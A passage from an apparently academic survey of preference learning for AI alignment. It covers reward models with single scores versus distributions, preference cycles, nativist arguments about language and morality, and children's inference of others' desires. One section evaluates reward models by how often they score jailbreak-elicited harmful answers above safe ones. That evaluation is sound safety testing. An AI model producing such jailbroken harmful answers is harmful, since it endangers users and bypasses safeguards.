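where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This can fit the two groups almost perfectly. Give A a mean of 13.6 and a standard deviation of 100, and give B and C means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.1. The formula then predicts 55% for A over B, 55% for A over C and practically 100% for B over C. A has the highest mean, but a cautious chatbot that looks at the bottom 1% of each distribution would choose B. The model can't represent a cycle, though, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

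They tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The reward model isn't given the criterion each annotator used. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The distributions in this table come from a second version, which spreads probability over a fixed list of scores.

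| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom 1% of distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious rule, which avoids responses that are good on one criterion and terrible on the other. Learning a distribution did not help by itself. The distributions also revealed the mixed instructions. In the simpler version, the text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models rather than chatbots trained on them, and caution suits jailbreaks unusually well. In the college example, caution could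 favor either response, depending on whether the annoyance of the many or the loss to the few reaches the bottom 1%.

### A score that holds nearby

The single score is easier to defend as a local approximation than as a complete description of what people want. If the comparisons are between pairs of responses that the chatbot currently produces, then by the Borda argument the fitted scores rank each response by its average win rate against the chatbot's current output. That average is a single number even if the underlying preferences contain cycles. A chatbot shifted slightly towards responses with above-average scores beats the current one more than half the time.

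An equation in Horwitz and colleagues supports a version of this. Companies usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from the model it started as. With that penalty, the Nash solution changes each response's log-probability in proportion to that response's win rate against the solution itself, plus a constant that is the same for all responses. At the solution, the learner therefore needs only one number per response, its win rate.

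The scores stop being valid once the chatbot's mix of responses changes. In the 70% cycle, all three responses win half the time against an even mix. If the chatbot drifts to giving A 60% of the time and the others 20% each, C's win rate against its output rises to 58%, A's stays at 50% and B's falls to 42%. If the chatbot then moves far towards C, B will soon do best. A company can keep up by collecting fresh comparisons and refitting the scores after every modest change, but this loses part of the saving in data that made a single score attractive. If the company instead trains a reward model once and then optimises hard against it, the scores are never corrected.

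### How often real comparisons break the assumptions

Theory alone gives little idea of how common cycles are in actual training data. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if annotators' rankings are random, the probability of a cycle among majority preferences approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. With three annotators and three responses, the probability is only 5.6%, since 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. Real annotators agree much more than random ones would, so these probabilities are poor estimates for real data.

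Recent measurements of cyclic preferences mostly concern language models, which are relevant because companies also use them as annotators. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had three models judge long answers to questions and checked for cycles among sets of three answers. The rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition that Bradley–Terry also implies. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then the rate at which A beats C must be at least the larger of those two rates. The 55–45 example violates this without containing a cycle, because B always beats C but A beats C only 55% of the time. The models' choices violated the condition by more than chance in every combination of model and dataset that remained after further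 controls, and several orderings predicted the choices better than one.

Few comparable rates are available for human annotators, partly because common datasets can't reveal cycles. In the Anthropic data, each conversation has two possible replies, and a cycle needs at least three. A single score may fit such data well simply because the data lacks the comparisons that would contradict it.

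## Nativist arguments about language, morals and values

The restrictions described so far came from designers, who chose the features, the behavioural model or a single score for each response. Children generalise far beyond the examples they meet, so they must have inductive biases too. Nativists about a capacity, such as language or morality, hold that these biases include innate structure specific to that capacity, in addition to a general ability to learn. If they are right about morals or values, a machine without the same structure might need much more data than a child to learn what people want, or might never learn it.

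Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, explains that nativists and empiricists both accept complex innate learning systems but disagree about whether any of them serve a single domain, such as language. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, an empiricist, explains language through innate abilities to find patterns, work out what other people are thinking and cooperate, all of which have other uses.

### The poverty of the stimulus

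Noam Chomsky made the best-known case for nativism, an argument that linguists call the poverty of the stimulus. In Dupre's reconstruction, it runs as follows for any piece of linguistic knowledge T:

1. Children acquire T.
2. They hear certain utterances in certain situations.
3. They have general-purpose learning mechanisms, such as statistical inference.
4. Those mechanisms cannot get T from what children hear.
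5. Therefore, something else that helps children acquire T is innate.
6. That something is specific to language.
7. Therefore, children have innate structure specific to language.

Researchers can test the claim that general learning mechanisms would fail by building such learners. The claim that the missing innate ingredient is specific to language needs separate evidence, since a bias that helps with grammar may also help with other things. This ingredient could be a hard restriction on the grammars a child considers or a soft bias towards some of them.

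Chomsky's most famous example concerns English questions. At least two rules could turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?" One moves the first "is" to the front, and the other moves the "is" of the main clause. Applied to "The man who is tall is in the room", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is in the room?", while the second gives the correct "Is the man who is tall in the room?" Chomsky claimed that a person may live for years without hearing a question that distinguishes the rules, and that a general-purpose learner would find the first rule simpler. Yet children, he claimed, never make the mistake that rule predicts. He inferred that they consider only rules that refer to a sentence's structure.

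### Learning from positive examples alone

Another version of the argument assumes only that children hear correct sentences and get no reliable information about which sentences are wrong. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this seriously limits what can be learned. In his setting, a language is a set of sentences, and the learner receives them one at a time, in any order, with each appearing at least once. The learner guesses the language after each sentence, and succeeds if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it again. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

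The proof also works for preferences. Suppose a music service has an endless catalogue and sees only which songs a person plays. Its hypotheses are that the person likes songs 1 to n, for some number n, or likes every song. If a learner gets all the finite cases right and sees song 1 played over and over, it must eventually guess "only song 1", because a person who likes nothing else would produce the same record. Song 2 is then played until the learner guesses "songs 1 and 2", then song 3, and so on forever. Every song gets played, so the record is that of a person who likes everything, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles.

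A learner that guesses "every song" from the start has the opposite problem. If the person stops at song 10, no song they play will contradict the guess.

Removing "every song" from the hypothesis space solves this. The learner can then guess that the person likes everything up to the highest-numbered song so far, and will always end up right. The space still contains infinitely many hypotheses, so the theorem only requires excluding certain combinations of hypotheses, not making the space small.

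The theorem does not apply to preference comparisons, because they also record what the person rejected. If someone who likes only ten songs chooses silence over song 11, the learner can immediately rule out the hypothesis that they like every song. Gold proved that a learner can succeed on a very wide class of languages if it eventually finds out, for every possible sentence, whether it belongs to the language. The learner lists the hypotheses in some order and always guesses the first one consistent with the data so far. Clicks, plays and demonstrations give only positive examples, unless the learner treats each as a choice from a set, as Jeon and colleagues do. To do that, it has to know which options the person passed over. Gold's positive result also doesn't limit how long learning takes, so the earlier bounds on sample complexity still matter.

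The theorem is less damaging to empiricism than it may seem. It requires the learner to succeed whatever order the examples come in, even one designed to mislead it. If examples arrive at random, the learner can also draw inferences from the ones that don't appear. For instance, a person who liked every song in a large catalogue would be unlikely to play the same ten a thousand times. The theorem also doesn't show that a restriction on hypotheses has to be innate or specific to language.

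Learners can avoid overgeneralizing from positive examples by starting with the narrowest hypothesis that fits, and there is some evidence that children do this. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" means that he ordered neither. The equivalent sentence in Mandarin means that there was at least one he didn't order. A child learning English who began with the Mandarin meaning would never hear a counterexample, because the looser meaning is also true whenever an adult uses the sentence correctly. Dupre cites studies in which children learning Mandarin, Japanese, Russian and Turkish first gave such sentences the stricter English meaning, which they couldn't have copied from their parents. In a related case, however, children learning Korean seemed to pick a meaning at random. Dupre thinks the bias looks specific to language, at least initially, but a preference for narrow hypotheses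 would help in any domain where a learner sees only positive examples.

### Is the evidence really missing?

In 2002, Pullum and Scholz examined four of the standard examples and argued that linguists had rarely checked what children hear. They found sentences of the supposedly missing kinds in ordinary texts and concluded that the argument "still awaits even a single good supporting example" (quoted in the lecture notes *Origins of Moral Psychology*). Legate and Yang replied the same year with counts from recordings of adults talking to a child. Fewer than one question in a thousand was of the kind that distinguishes between Chomsky's two rules, which they considered too few to explain why children learn the right rule so early.

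According to the lecture notes, there has been one good example since then, from Lidz, Waxman and Freedman in 2003. They showed 18-month-olds a yellow bottle and then two more bottles, one yellow and one blue. Asked about "another one", the infants looked at the yellow bottle, so they took "one" to mean "yellow bottle" and not just "bottle". Parents rarely say anything that would settle this. But Regier and Gahl argued in 2004 that a statistical learner could learn this from what parents don't say. If "one" could refer to any bottle, it would sometimes refer to a bottle of another colour, and the learner would notice that this never happened.

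Dupre thinks other examples are harder for empiricists to explain. English speakers know without being told that "What will Selim sell his car and?" is not a possible question, even though every other question they know suggests a way to form it. Deaf children whose families don't sign invent gesture systems that share many structural properties with spoken languages. This is strong evidence that children contribute something of their own, but it doesn't show whether that contribution is specific to language.

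### What language models add

A language model that learned the disputed grammar would show that a learner can acquire it from data. The largest models are poor evidence that children could do the same, because these models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by age five. Researchers therefore hold a regular competition, the BabyLM Challenge, for models that train on only 10 million or 100 million words.

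These small models learn a lot of grammar. GPT-BERT, the winner of the 2024 round, was tested on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. It gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 81% of pairs after training on 10 million words and about 86% after 100 million, where guessing would give 50%. Models can also learn some grammar without direct examples. Misra and Mahowald removed the unusual English construction in "a beautiful five days" from a corpus of 100 million words. A model trained on the rest still learned to score it higher than scrambled versions, apparently by generalising from related phrases.

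Empiricists have had less success with Chomsky's own example, how children learn to form questions. In 2023, Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on transcripts of speech to children and tested how they formed questions. The networks learned the general statistics of the text, but their mistakes fitted the word-order rule better than the structural one. So children have some advantage over those networks. It could be innate knowledge of grammar, or it could be that children know what the sentences are about.

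Text-only models have no access to the situations in which people speak. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on video and speech from a camera that one child wore at times over about a year and a half. The network matched words to new pictures about as well as CLIP, an image model trained on vastly more data. This was a test of vocabulary, and nobody yet knows whether the approach extends to abstract grammar.

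A successful model also counts against nativism only if it has no equivalent bias. Engineers designed the transformer, the standard network for language, to find connections between distant words, an ability that may be part of what nativists say children need. Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 that models learn real languages more easily than artificial ones that no human community uses, such as those with the words in reverse order. According to the encyclopedia, this makes the models more like people but weaker as evidence against innate biases, unless the preference comes from general limits on finding patterns.

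Some linguists reject the comparison between language models and human learners. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, in *Large language models are not about natural language*, argue that models need vast amounts of data and analyse strings of words, while people have an internal system that builds hierarchical thoughts. The results from smaller corpora weaken their argument about data. The claim about hierarchy is harder to test, because two systems can produce the same sentences from different rules. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem raises the same difficulty for preferences.

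### A grammar of morals

John Rawls suggested in 1971 that moral judgments might resemble judgments about grammar, and John Mikhail, a legal scholar, has developed the comparison in most detail. People readily judge moral cases they have never encountered, so Mikhail reasons that they must rely on a set of principles rather than a list of answers. He also argues that these principles are too intricate for children to have learned from the instruction they get.

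His main evidence comes from trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In 2007, Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues reported answers from several thousand visitors to a website. Nearly nine in ten thought it permissible to throw the switch, but only about one in ten thought it permissible to push the man, although each act kills one person to save five.

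These cases differ in several ways, such as whether the agent touches the victim, so the survey included a closer pair. In both versions, the side track loops back towards the five. In one, the trolley stops only because it hits a large man on the loop. In the other, a heavy object behind the man stops it, and his death is a side effect. A little over half of people judged it permissible to divert the trolley in the first version, and about seven in ten did in the second. Most people who judged the switch and the footbridge differently couldn't give a reason that explained the difference. Mikhail compares them to speakers who can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical but can't state the rule it breaks.

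On his account, the mind converts a story into a structured description before judging it. The description sets out what the agent does, what this causes, which effects are harmful, and whether each effect is the agent's goal, a means to it or a side effect. Most of this information isn't in the story, so the listener has to supply it. The mind then applies principles to the description. One prohibits touching people harmfully without their consent. Another, the principle of double effect, allows some harmful acts if the harm is only a side effect of achieving a greater good and there is no better option. Pushing the man uses his body as a means, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect.

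Mikhail adds that three- and four-year-olds already use intention to distinguish acts with the same result, and that every natural language seems to have ways to say that an act is obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

The philosopher Susan Dwyer argues from children's ability to tell moral rules from conventional ones. By about the age of four, children treat hitting as wrong even if a teacher allows it, but treat talking in class as wrong only where there is a rule against it. Parents tell children off for both and seldom explain the difference, so Dwyer concludes that children are innately prepared to make this distinction. She and Mikhail don't claim that specific moral codes are innate, only that a moral grammar would limit the codes a child could learn, as a universal grammar limits languages, and that each culture would determine the rest.

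Awad and colleagues (2020) collected trolley judgments from 70,000 people in 42 countries, and the results partly support the idea of a common moral grammar. People in every country found the switch case most acceptable, the loop case less so and the footbridge case least, but the proportions varied a great deal between countries. A common grammar predicts this shared order, but one would also expect it if every society teaches children not to attack people.

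### How a child could learn the rules

Many rules forbid people from causing an outcome without requiring them to prevent it. A rule against littering, for example, forbids dropping rubbish but doesn't oblige anyone to pick up what others have dropped. Adults seldom explain this distinction to children, so it looks like a good candidate for the poverty of the stimulus argument. But Nichols and colleagues argued in 2016 that a general-purpose statistical learner would infer the distinction from a few examples.

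They used what statisticians call the size principle. If examples of violations come at random from everything a rule forbids, then

P(n examples | rule) = (1 / number of kinds of violation)ⁿ

for any rule that forbids all the examples. Suppose a narrow rule forbids five ways of making a mess, and a broad rule forbids those and five ways of leaving someone else's mess in place. Each example of a child making a mess is twice as likely under the narrow rule. After five such examples, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 2⁵ = 32 to one. A child who started out thinking the broad rule four times as likely would now favour the narrow one by eight to one.

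Nichols and colleagues found that almost all the rule violations in a sample of speech to children concerned things the child had done. They also taught adults invented rules by example. When every example was an act, people mostly concluded that the rule covered only acts, but when some examples involved letting something happen, they extended the rule to cover that too.

This is a good answer to the claim that rules about acts must be innate. But the model's learner starts with both rules in its hypothesis space, and the model doesn't explain how children get the concepts of acting, allowing and intending that the rules depend on. The participants were adults who had lived with such rules for years. The trolley cases also depend on the difference between means and side effects, which a learner would need separate examples to learn. The calculation also assumes random sampling, and if parents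 never bother to mention other people's messes, the child can infer much less from their silence.

In *Is morality a gadget?*, Heyes (2019) argues that the whole debate neglects culture. She distinguishes learning about people, by observing what they do, from learning from people, who pass on what they know. For example, children in West Africa learn from adults how to make bitter manioc safe to eat by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it. A child who relied on trial and error would probably die of cyanide poisoning first. Moral knowledge could spread the same way, even without explicit lessons, because adults reveal it through their emotional reactions and choice of words. Cultures whose morals worked well could then pass them on, so morality could become well adapted to social life with little genetic change.

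Heyes writes that she set out to discover whether morality is a product of culture and failed, partly because many psychologists treat any ability that appears early as innate. One of her examples is the widespread view that babies inherit a tendency to be distressed by other people's distress. In a 1971 study, newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries than at those of another newborn, and less at the cries of a six-month-old. We wouldn't expect this pattern if babies inherited a concern for others, but it makes sense if they learn to associate crying with distress by hearing themselves cry when upset. Such reactions can also change quickly in adults. In another experiment, people who smiled while they saw someone grimace, or the reverse, on only 16 occasions then tended to respond to others' expressions with the opposite one.

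### Infants, helpers and hinderers

The most influential evidence for innate morality came from a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom. Infants watched a red circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. A yellow triangle pushed it up from below, and a blue square pushed it back down. When an experimenter offered the infants both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

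In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf and colleagues (2012) noticed that the climber collided with both the helper and the hinderer, and that it bounced up and down when it reached the top. The infants might simply have liked the character they associated with bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom of the hill instead, infants preferred the hinderer. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied with experiments that compared the effects of bouncing and of the direction of the climber's gaze. She concluded that infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards the top of the hill, which made its goal clear, and that bouncing didn't explain the preference.

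Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. Heyes cites a 2018 count in which only 37% of experiments by other researchers found it. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed Hamlin's detailed advice on procedure, but 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, which is the result expected by chance.

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2025) then reported a much larger test by ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants, and 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, provided usable data. Of those who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper. In a control group that saw characters push an object with no eyes, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The effect in infants of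 this age is therefore either absent or much smaller than the 2007 results suggested.

The hill is only one of several scenarios, and the broader evidence is more favourable. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, cite meta-analyses that find an overall preference for helpers even after including failed replications. In their own study, infants watched online videos in which one puppet returned a bear's lost ball and another ran off with it. Twenty-two of 24 infants then looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6 for the hinderer. But the preference was fragile. In a second experiment with 48 infants, one of the puppets broke its pattern once after four consistent acts. Infants spent 54% of their looking time on the more helpful puppet, which wasn't clearly different from half, although another planned analysis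 did find a preference. When the inconsistent act came first, infants showed no sign of a preference.

The result with consistent puppets is strong for a small sample, but it comes from a group that includes an author of the 2007 experiment, and looking at a character does not necessarily mean approving of it. Even a reliable preference at eleven months could reflect learning. By that age, babies have had many people give them things and take things away, and they already use such experience to infer what others want.

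### Values, drives and constraints

Nativists about morality make very different kinds of claims. Some think that particular values are innate, such as an aversion to sex with siblings. Others think evolution supplied drives, such as hunger or pleasure in company, which train a person's values over a lifetime. Mikhail and Dwyer argue for constraints on learning that limit the rules a child will consider but do not determine most of the content.

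A designer would have to use each of these differently. Innate values could go directly into the learner's prior. An innate constraint would let the designer exclude whole classes of rules that no human community would follow. If only the drives are innate, two people with identical drives can end up with opposite values, so the learner would also need information about what had happened to each person. The helper experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because an infant could value helping as such, find it rewarding to see a struggle end, or be quick to sort characters into groups by how they behave.

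Theories of innate structure also have to explain where the structure came from. Dupre describes how this problem changed linguistics. In the 1980s, many linguists thought children were born with a set of switches, one of which settled whether verbs come before or after their objects. Such switches would make learning easy, but it was hard to see why evolution would have produced one for word order, since no group's survival depended on which order it used. Chomsky's later theory therefore proposed that little is specific to language beyond an operation that combines two expressions into a larger one. Values raise a similar question about how much detail genes can specify.

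### What the genome can point to

Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that genes can't directly specify most human values. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants a neural network to care about trees. The network will develop some representation of trees during training, but nobody can say beforehand where it will be or what it will look like, so the engineer can't connect a reward to it in advance. Similarly, a person's concept of death forms through learning, at no predictable place in the brain. The genome can't search a finished brain for that concept, so it can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. The same argument applies to thoughts about cheating on a partner, having lower status than someone or helping one's family.

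The genome can use signals whose location is predictable. For example, it could connect retinal cells to a crude detector for baby-like faces, and the detector to a reward. On this view, evolution supplied fairly simple circuits and learning algorithms, and values developed from these through experience.

Turner argues that the genome probably can't locate concepts by relying on them to form in roughly the same place in everyone, because brain areas develop very differently in people born blind. If concern for others depended on a circuit that checked a fixed location, blind people should lack some of that concern, and they don't. He presents his conclusion as plausible, not proven, and his latest estimate of the chance that the genome can access several such concepts is about 3%.

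Turner may be right that genes can't point to learned concepts directly, but imprinting in birds suggests that a particular value could still develop reliably if a simple cue picks out its object at the right age. A newly hatched chick can attach itself to its mother without an innate concept of her. It needs only a rough detector for large moving things and a short period in which it attaches itself to whatever triggers the detector. After that, it relies on its learned picture of that object. As this mechanism would predict, chicks sometimes follow people instead. Aversion to sex with siblings may develop similarly. Unrelated children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim rarely married each other, which suggests that the aversion comes from a shared childhood and needs no innate concept of a sibling.

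Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its relevance to AI safety, gives innate circuits a larger role. He divides the brain into a system that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a much smaller steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are largely innate. The steering system sends out rewards and triggers reactions such as fear, and the rest of the brain learns to predict what the steering system will do.

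An innate reaction can become attached to a learned concept. Suppose a brainstem circuit responds to slithering movement. Each time it fires, it sends a training signal to a predictor that receives input from large parts of the cortex. The predictor gradually learns which patterns of activity precede the signal, and these will include the person's concept of a snake, wherever it is located. Eventually, just thinking of a snake can cause fear. The genome has specified the detector, the predictor and the connection between them, but not the location of the concept.

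Byrnes thinks that compassion, the desire for status and other social motives also depend on specific innate circuits, and that a person without those circuits would have very different values. If he is right, innate drives are useful but incomplete evidence for a preference learner trying to work out what someone values. They help explain why nearly everyone wants food, comfort and company, but a person's commitment to a religion or a football club depends on what they have learned to associate with those rewards.

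### Evolved motives as a starting point

Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed in 2016 that value learning should start from motives that humans share with other mammals. They treated human values as a combination of these motives, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. Their account of the motives drew on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in mammals: seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, panic at separation, and play.

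A simple version would score an option as

r(option) = w₁·d₁(option) + … + w₇·d₇(option) + c(option)

where each d measures how far the option satisfies one motive, each w is that motive's weight for the person, and c covers what cognition and culture add. Leaving out c would be a hard restriction to seven weights. By the rough formula for sample complexity, that would need about a hundredth of the data that the café learner needs to score 1,024 drinks separately. Keeping c but starting it near zero gives a soft bias, so that the learner can still discover, for example, that someone fasts for religious reasons.

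The proposal could also help against Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations, in which people want the opposite of what they seem to want. A prior that people dislike pain and want food makes these explanations very unlikely. This prior is still a normative assumption, because the designer chooses to treat what the drives favour as what the person wants. That seems right for someone who pulls their hand away from a hot stove, but not for a smoker who is trying to quit.

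A more ambitious proposal uses evolutionary psychology to define "human values" as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, including moral intuitions that help groups cooperate. Defenders admit that evolved intuitions clearly oppose human extinction but rank many other outcomes vaguely or not at all. Many reward functions would therefore be compatible with them. Defenders also accept that much current evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories without firm tests, so the field would have to progress a great deal before a machine could rely on it.

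Evolved motives can also conflict with the values that people endorse. A taste for sugar and fat helped our ancestors survive, but it now contributes to diabetes, and many people wish it were weaker. A machine that served this motive would give them more sugary and fatty food. Defenders of the evolutionary definition suggest asking what people would want if they knew more and could think for longer. This may be the right answer, but it replaces evolution with reflection as the standard.

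Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief might happen to be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values: natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally right, so a value's evolutionary origin undermines its justification. Philosophers have used such arguments against retribution, egoism and favouring our own species. Anyone who accepts them will think that an evolved prior gives extra weight to values that deserve suspicion.

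These debunking arguments are very controversial, and Dale and Saad don't assume that they succeed. One reply is that moral facts depend on human attitudes, so there is no independent truth that evolved values could fail to match. The arguments also assume that natural selection shaped the values in question. If Heyes is right that people learn much of their morality from their culture, the arguments apply to fewer values, but Sarma and Hay's mammalian motives would also explain less of what people care about. Debunking has little force against an evolved prior used only to predict what people want, because the prediction can be accurate whether or not what they want is justified.

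The greater obstacle to prediction is that nobody knows the circuits in enough detail. The formula with seven weights is simple only if the designer can already calculate how far any option satisfies care or play for a particular person, and Panksepp's work doesn't provide that calculation. Some psychologists, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, doubt that emotions such as fear have dedicated innate circuits. Byrnes regards the circuits behind human social instincts as largely unsolved. In 2018, Sarma and Hay, with Adam Safron, called for a programme to replicate the main findings on the neuroscience of human values before AI safety researchers built on them. The helper experiments support their caution. A designer who had relied on the 2007 results would have given a machine a strong prior about infants that a later test with a sample of 567 failed to confirm.

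## How people infer one another's preferences

If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, people must share assumptions about how wishes lead to actions. Psychologists have looked for these assumptions in infants. They have also built models of the assumptions to compare with what older children and adults conclude about other people's wishes.

### Reaching for a toy

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes the classic experiment, published by Amanda Woodward in 1998. Infants of six and nine months watched a person repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. In some trials the person reached to the same place as before, which now held the ball, and in others the person reached for the bear in its new place. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, and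 they looked longer when the person reached for the ball. They seem to have expected the person to keep the same goal, even though this took a different movement. They showed no such expectation when an inanimate object moved towards the toys.

A person who chooses a toy bear over a ball may like the bear or dislike the ball. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that researchers studying infants have usually assumed the first explanation. Both explanations predict that the person will choose the bear over the ball again, but they can predict different choices when a third toy replaces one of them.

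György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues found in 1995 that one-year-olds also expect agents to pursue goals efficiently. The infants watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. With the barrier gone, they looked longer when the circle made its old jump than when it went straight across, although they had never seen the straight path. An observer who expects efficiency will never conclude that the circle hates a place it keeps reaching by the shortest route, so this expectation serves as one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

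Gergely and Csibra call this way of interpreting actions the teleological stance. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), they argue that it comes before any idea of a mind. They compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a desire. On their account, infants first explain actions by goals and later extend these explanations to include desires.

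Infants also learn to infer immediate goals before more distant ones. Infants of five to ten months can infer the goal of a direct reach. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reports that when someone opens a box with a toy inside, toddlers and older infants infer that the person wants the toy, but younger infants don't.

### Crackers and broccoli

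In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested whether young children understand that other people's tastes can differ from their own. They gave 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods, showing pleasure at one and disgust at the other. She held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

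When the experimenter had enjoyed the crackers, about three-quarters of the children who responded in each age group gave her crackers. When she had enjoyed the broccoli, 69% of the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli, but 87% of the 14-month-olds still gave her crackers.

The 87% for the younger children is only seven out of eight, because most 14-month-olds gave the experimenter nothing, including 81% of those who had seen her enjoy the broccoli. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some of the children who gave nothing may have noticed that her taste conflicted with their own but not known how to respond. Results also varied with age among the 18-month-olds. When the experimenter wanted broccoli, the younger half were wrong 50% of the time and the older half 8%.

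### A squirrel with a box of toys

In 2010, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman tested whether three- and four-year-olds could infer a preference from choices alone, without a facial expression to show it. Each child watched a squirrel puppet look into a box and take out five red discs. The box held only red discs for some children, half red discs and half blue flowers for others, and only 18% red discs for the rest. The child then had to pick the toy that Squirrel liked from a disc, a flower and an unfamiliar yellow cylinder. Each child did this twice, with different toys.

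| Share of the chosen toy in the box | Chance that random picking gives five in a row | Times children picked that toy, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1 in 32 | 1.29 |
| 18% | About 1 in 5,300 | 1.67 |

Squirrel did the same thing each time, so the children must have considered what he passed over. The 0.96 in the top row was not reliably different from the 0.67 expected from guessing.

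Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explain these results with a model that economists use to predict purchases of cars and refrigerators. The model is the Boltzmann formula again, with each option's reward equal to the sum of its features' weights. Before any evidence, each weight is most likely to be near zero, a soft bias towards weak preferences. The child infers the weights from the choices using Bayes' rule. The model fitted the squirrel results closely, except that choices from the box of identical discs are uninformative under the model. Lucas and colleagues suggest that children may have thought Squirrel was free to take nothing, in which case even those choices would show some liking for discs.

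The model also predicts that children can tell how strong a preference is. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, 31 preschoolers watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had picked B more often in total, but 86% of the children inferred that it liked A better than B.

Lucas and colleagues explain the change between 14 and 18 months as a choice between a smaller hypothesis space, in which everybody has the same preferences, and a larger one, in which each person has their own. A child's family mostly likes what the child likes, so a few observations fit the smaller space well, and the child has no reason to adopt the larger one, which could have fitted almost any observations. As small disagreements accumulate, the larger space becomes more probable. In simulations, a learner that made this comparison first predicted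 that the experimenter would want crackers and later that she would want broccoli. The results came closer to the children's answers when the learner started out 90% confident that tastes are shared. But Lucas and colleagues invented the family's preferences for the simulations, which therefore show only that learning could produce the change.

A 2011 study by Ma and Xu supports the idea that evidence drives the change. In it, 16-month-olds watched an actor choose a boring toy six times. When most of the available toys were exciting, 44% of the infants later offered the actor a boring toy, compared with 9% when all the available toys were boring.

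### Reading a goal from a path

A learner needs more than a choice formula to interpret a walk across a room, because each step matters only for where it leads. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model an observer who imagines how a sensible agent would pursue each possible goal, then asks which goal makes the observed path most likely:

P(goal | path, surroundings) ∝ P(path | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

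Every step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so short paths are more likely than long ones. The last term specifies which goals the observer considers at all.

In one experiment, adults watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a maze with three marked goals. The animation paused at various points so they could rate how likely each goal was. In some mazes a wall blocked the direct way to goal B, and in others the wall had a gap. If the dot went around a solid wall, people thought it might be heading for A or B. If it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they thought B much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

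Baker and colleagues compared four versions of the observer's assumptions. In a second experiment, people saw the whole path before judging what the dot had wanted earlier. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and people's average ratings, with 16 people in each experiment:

| Assumption about the goal | Judged during the movement | Judged in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
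| It never changes | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| It never changes, but the dot may stop somewhere first | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| It occasionally changes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

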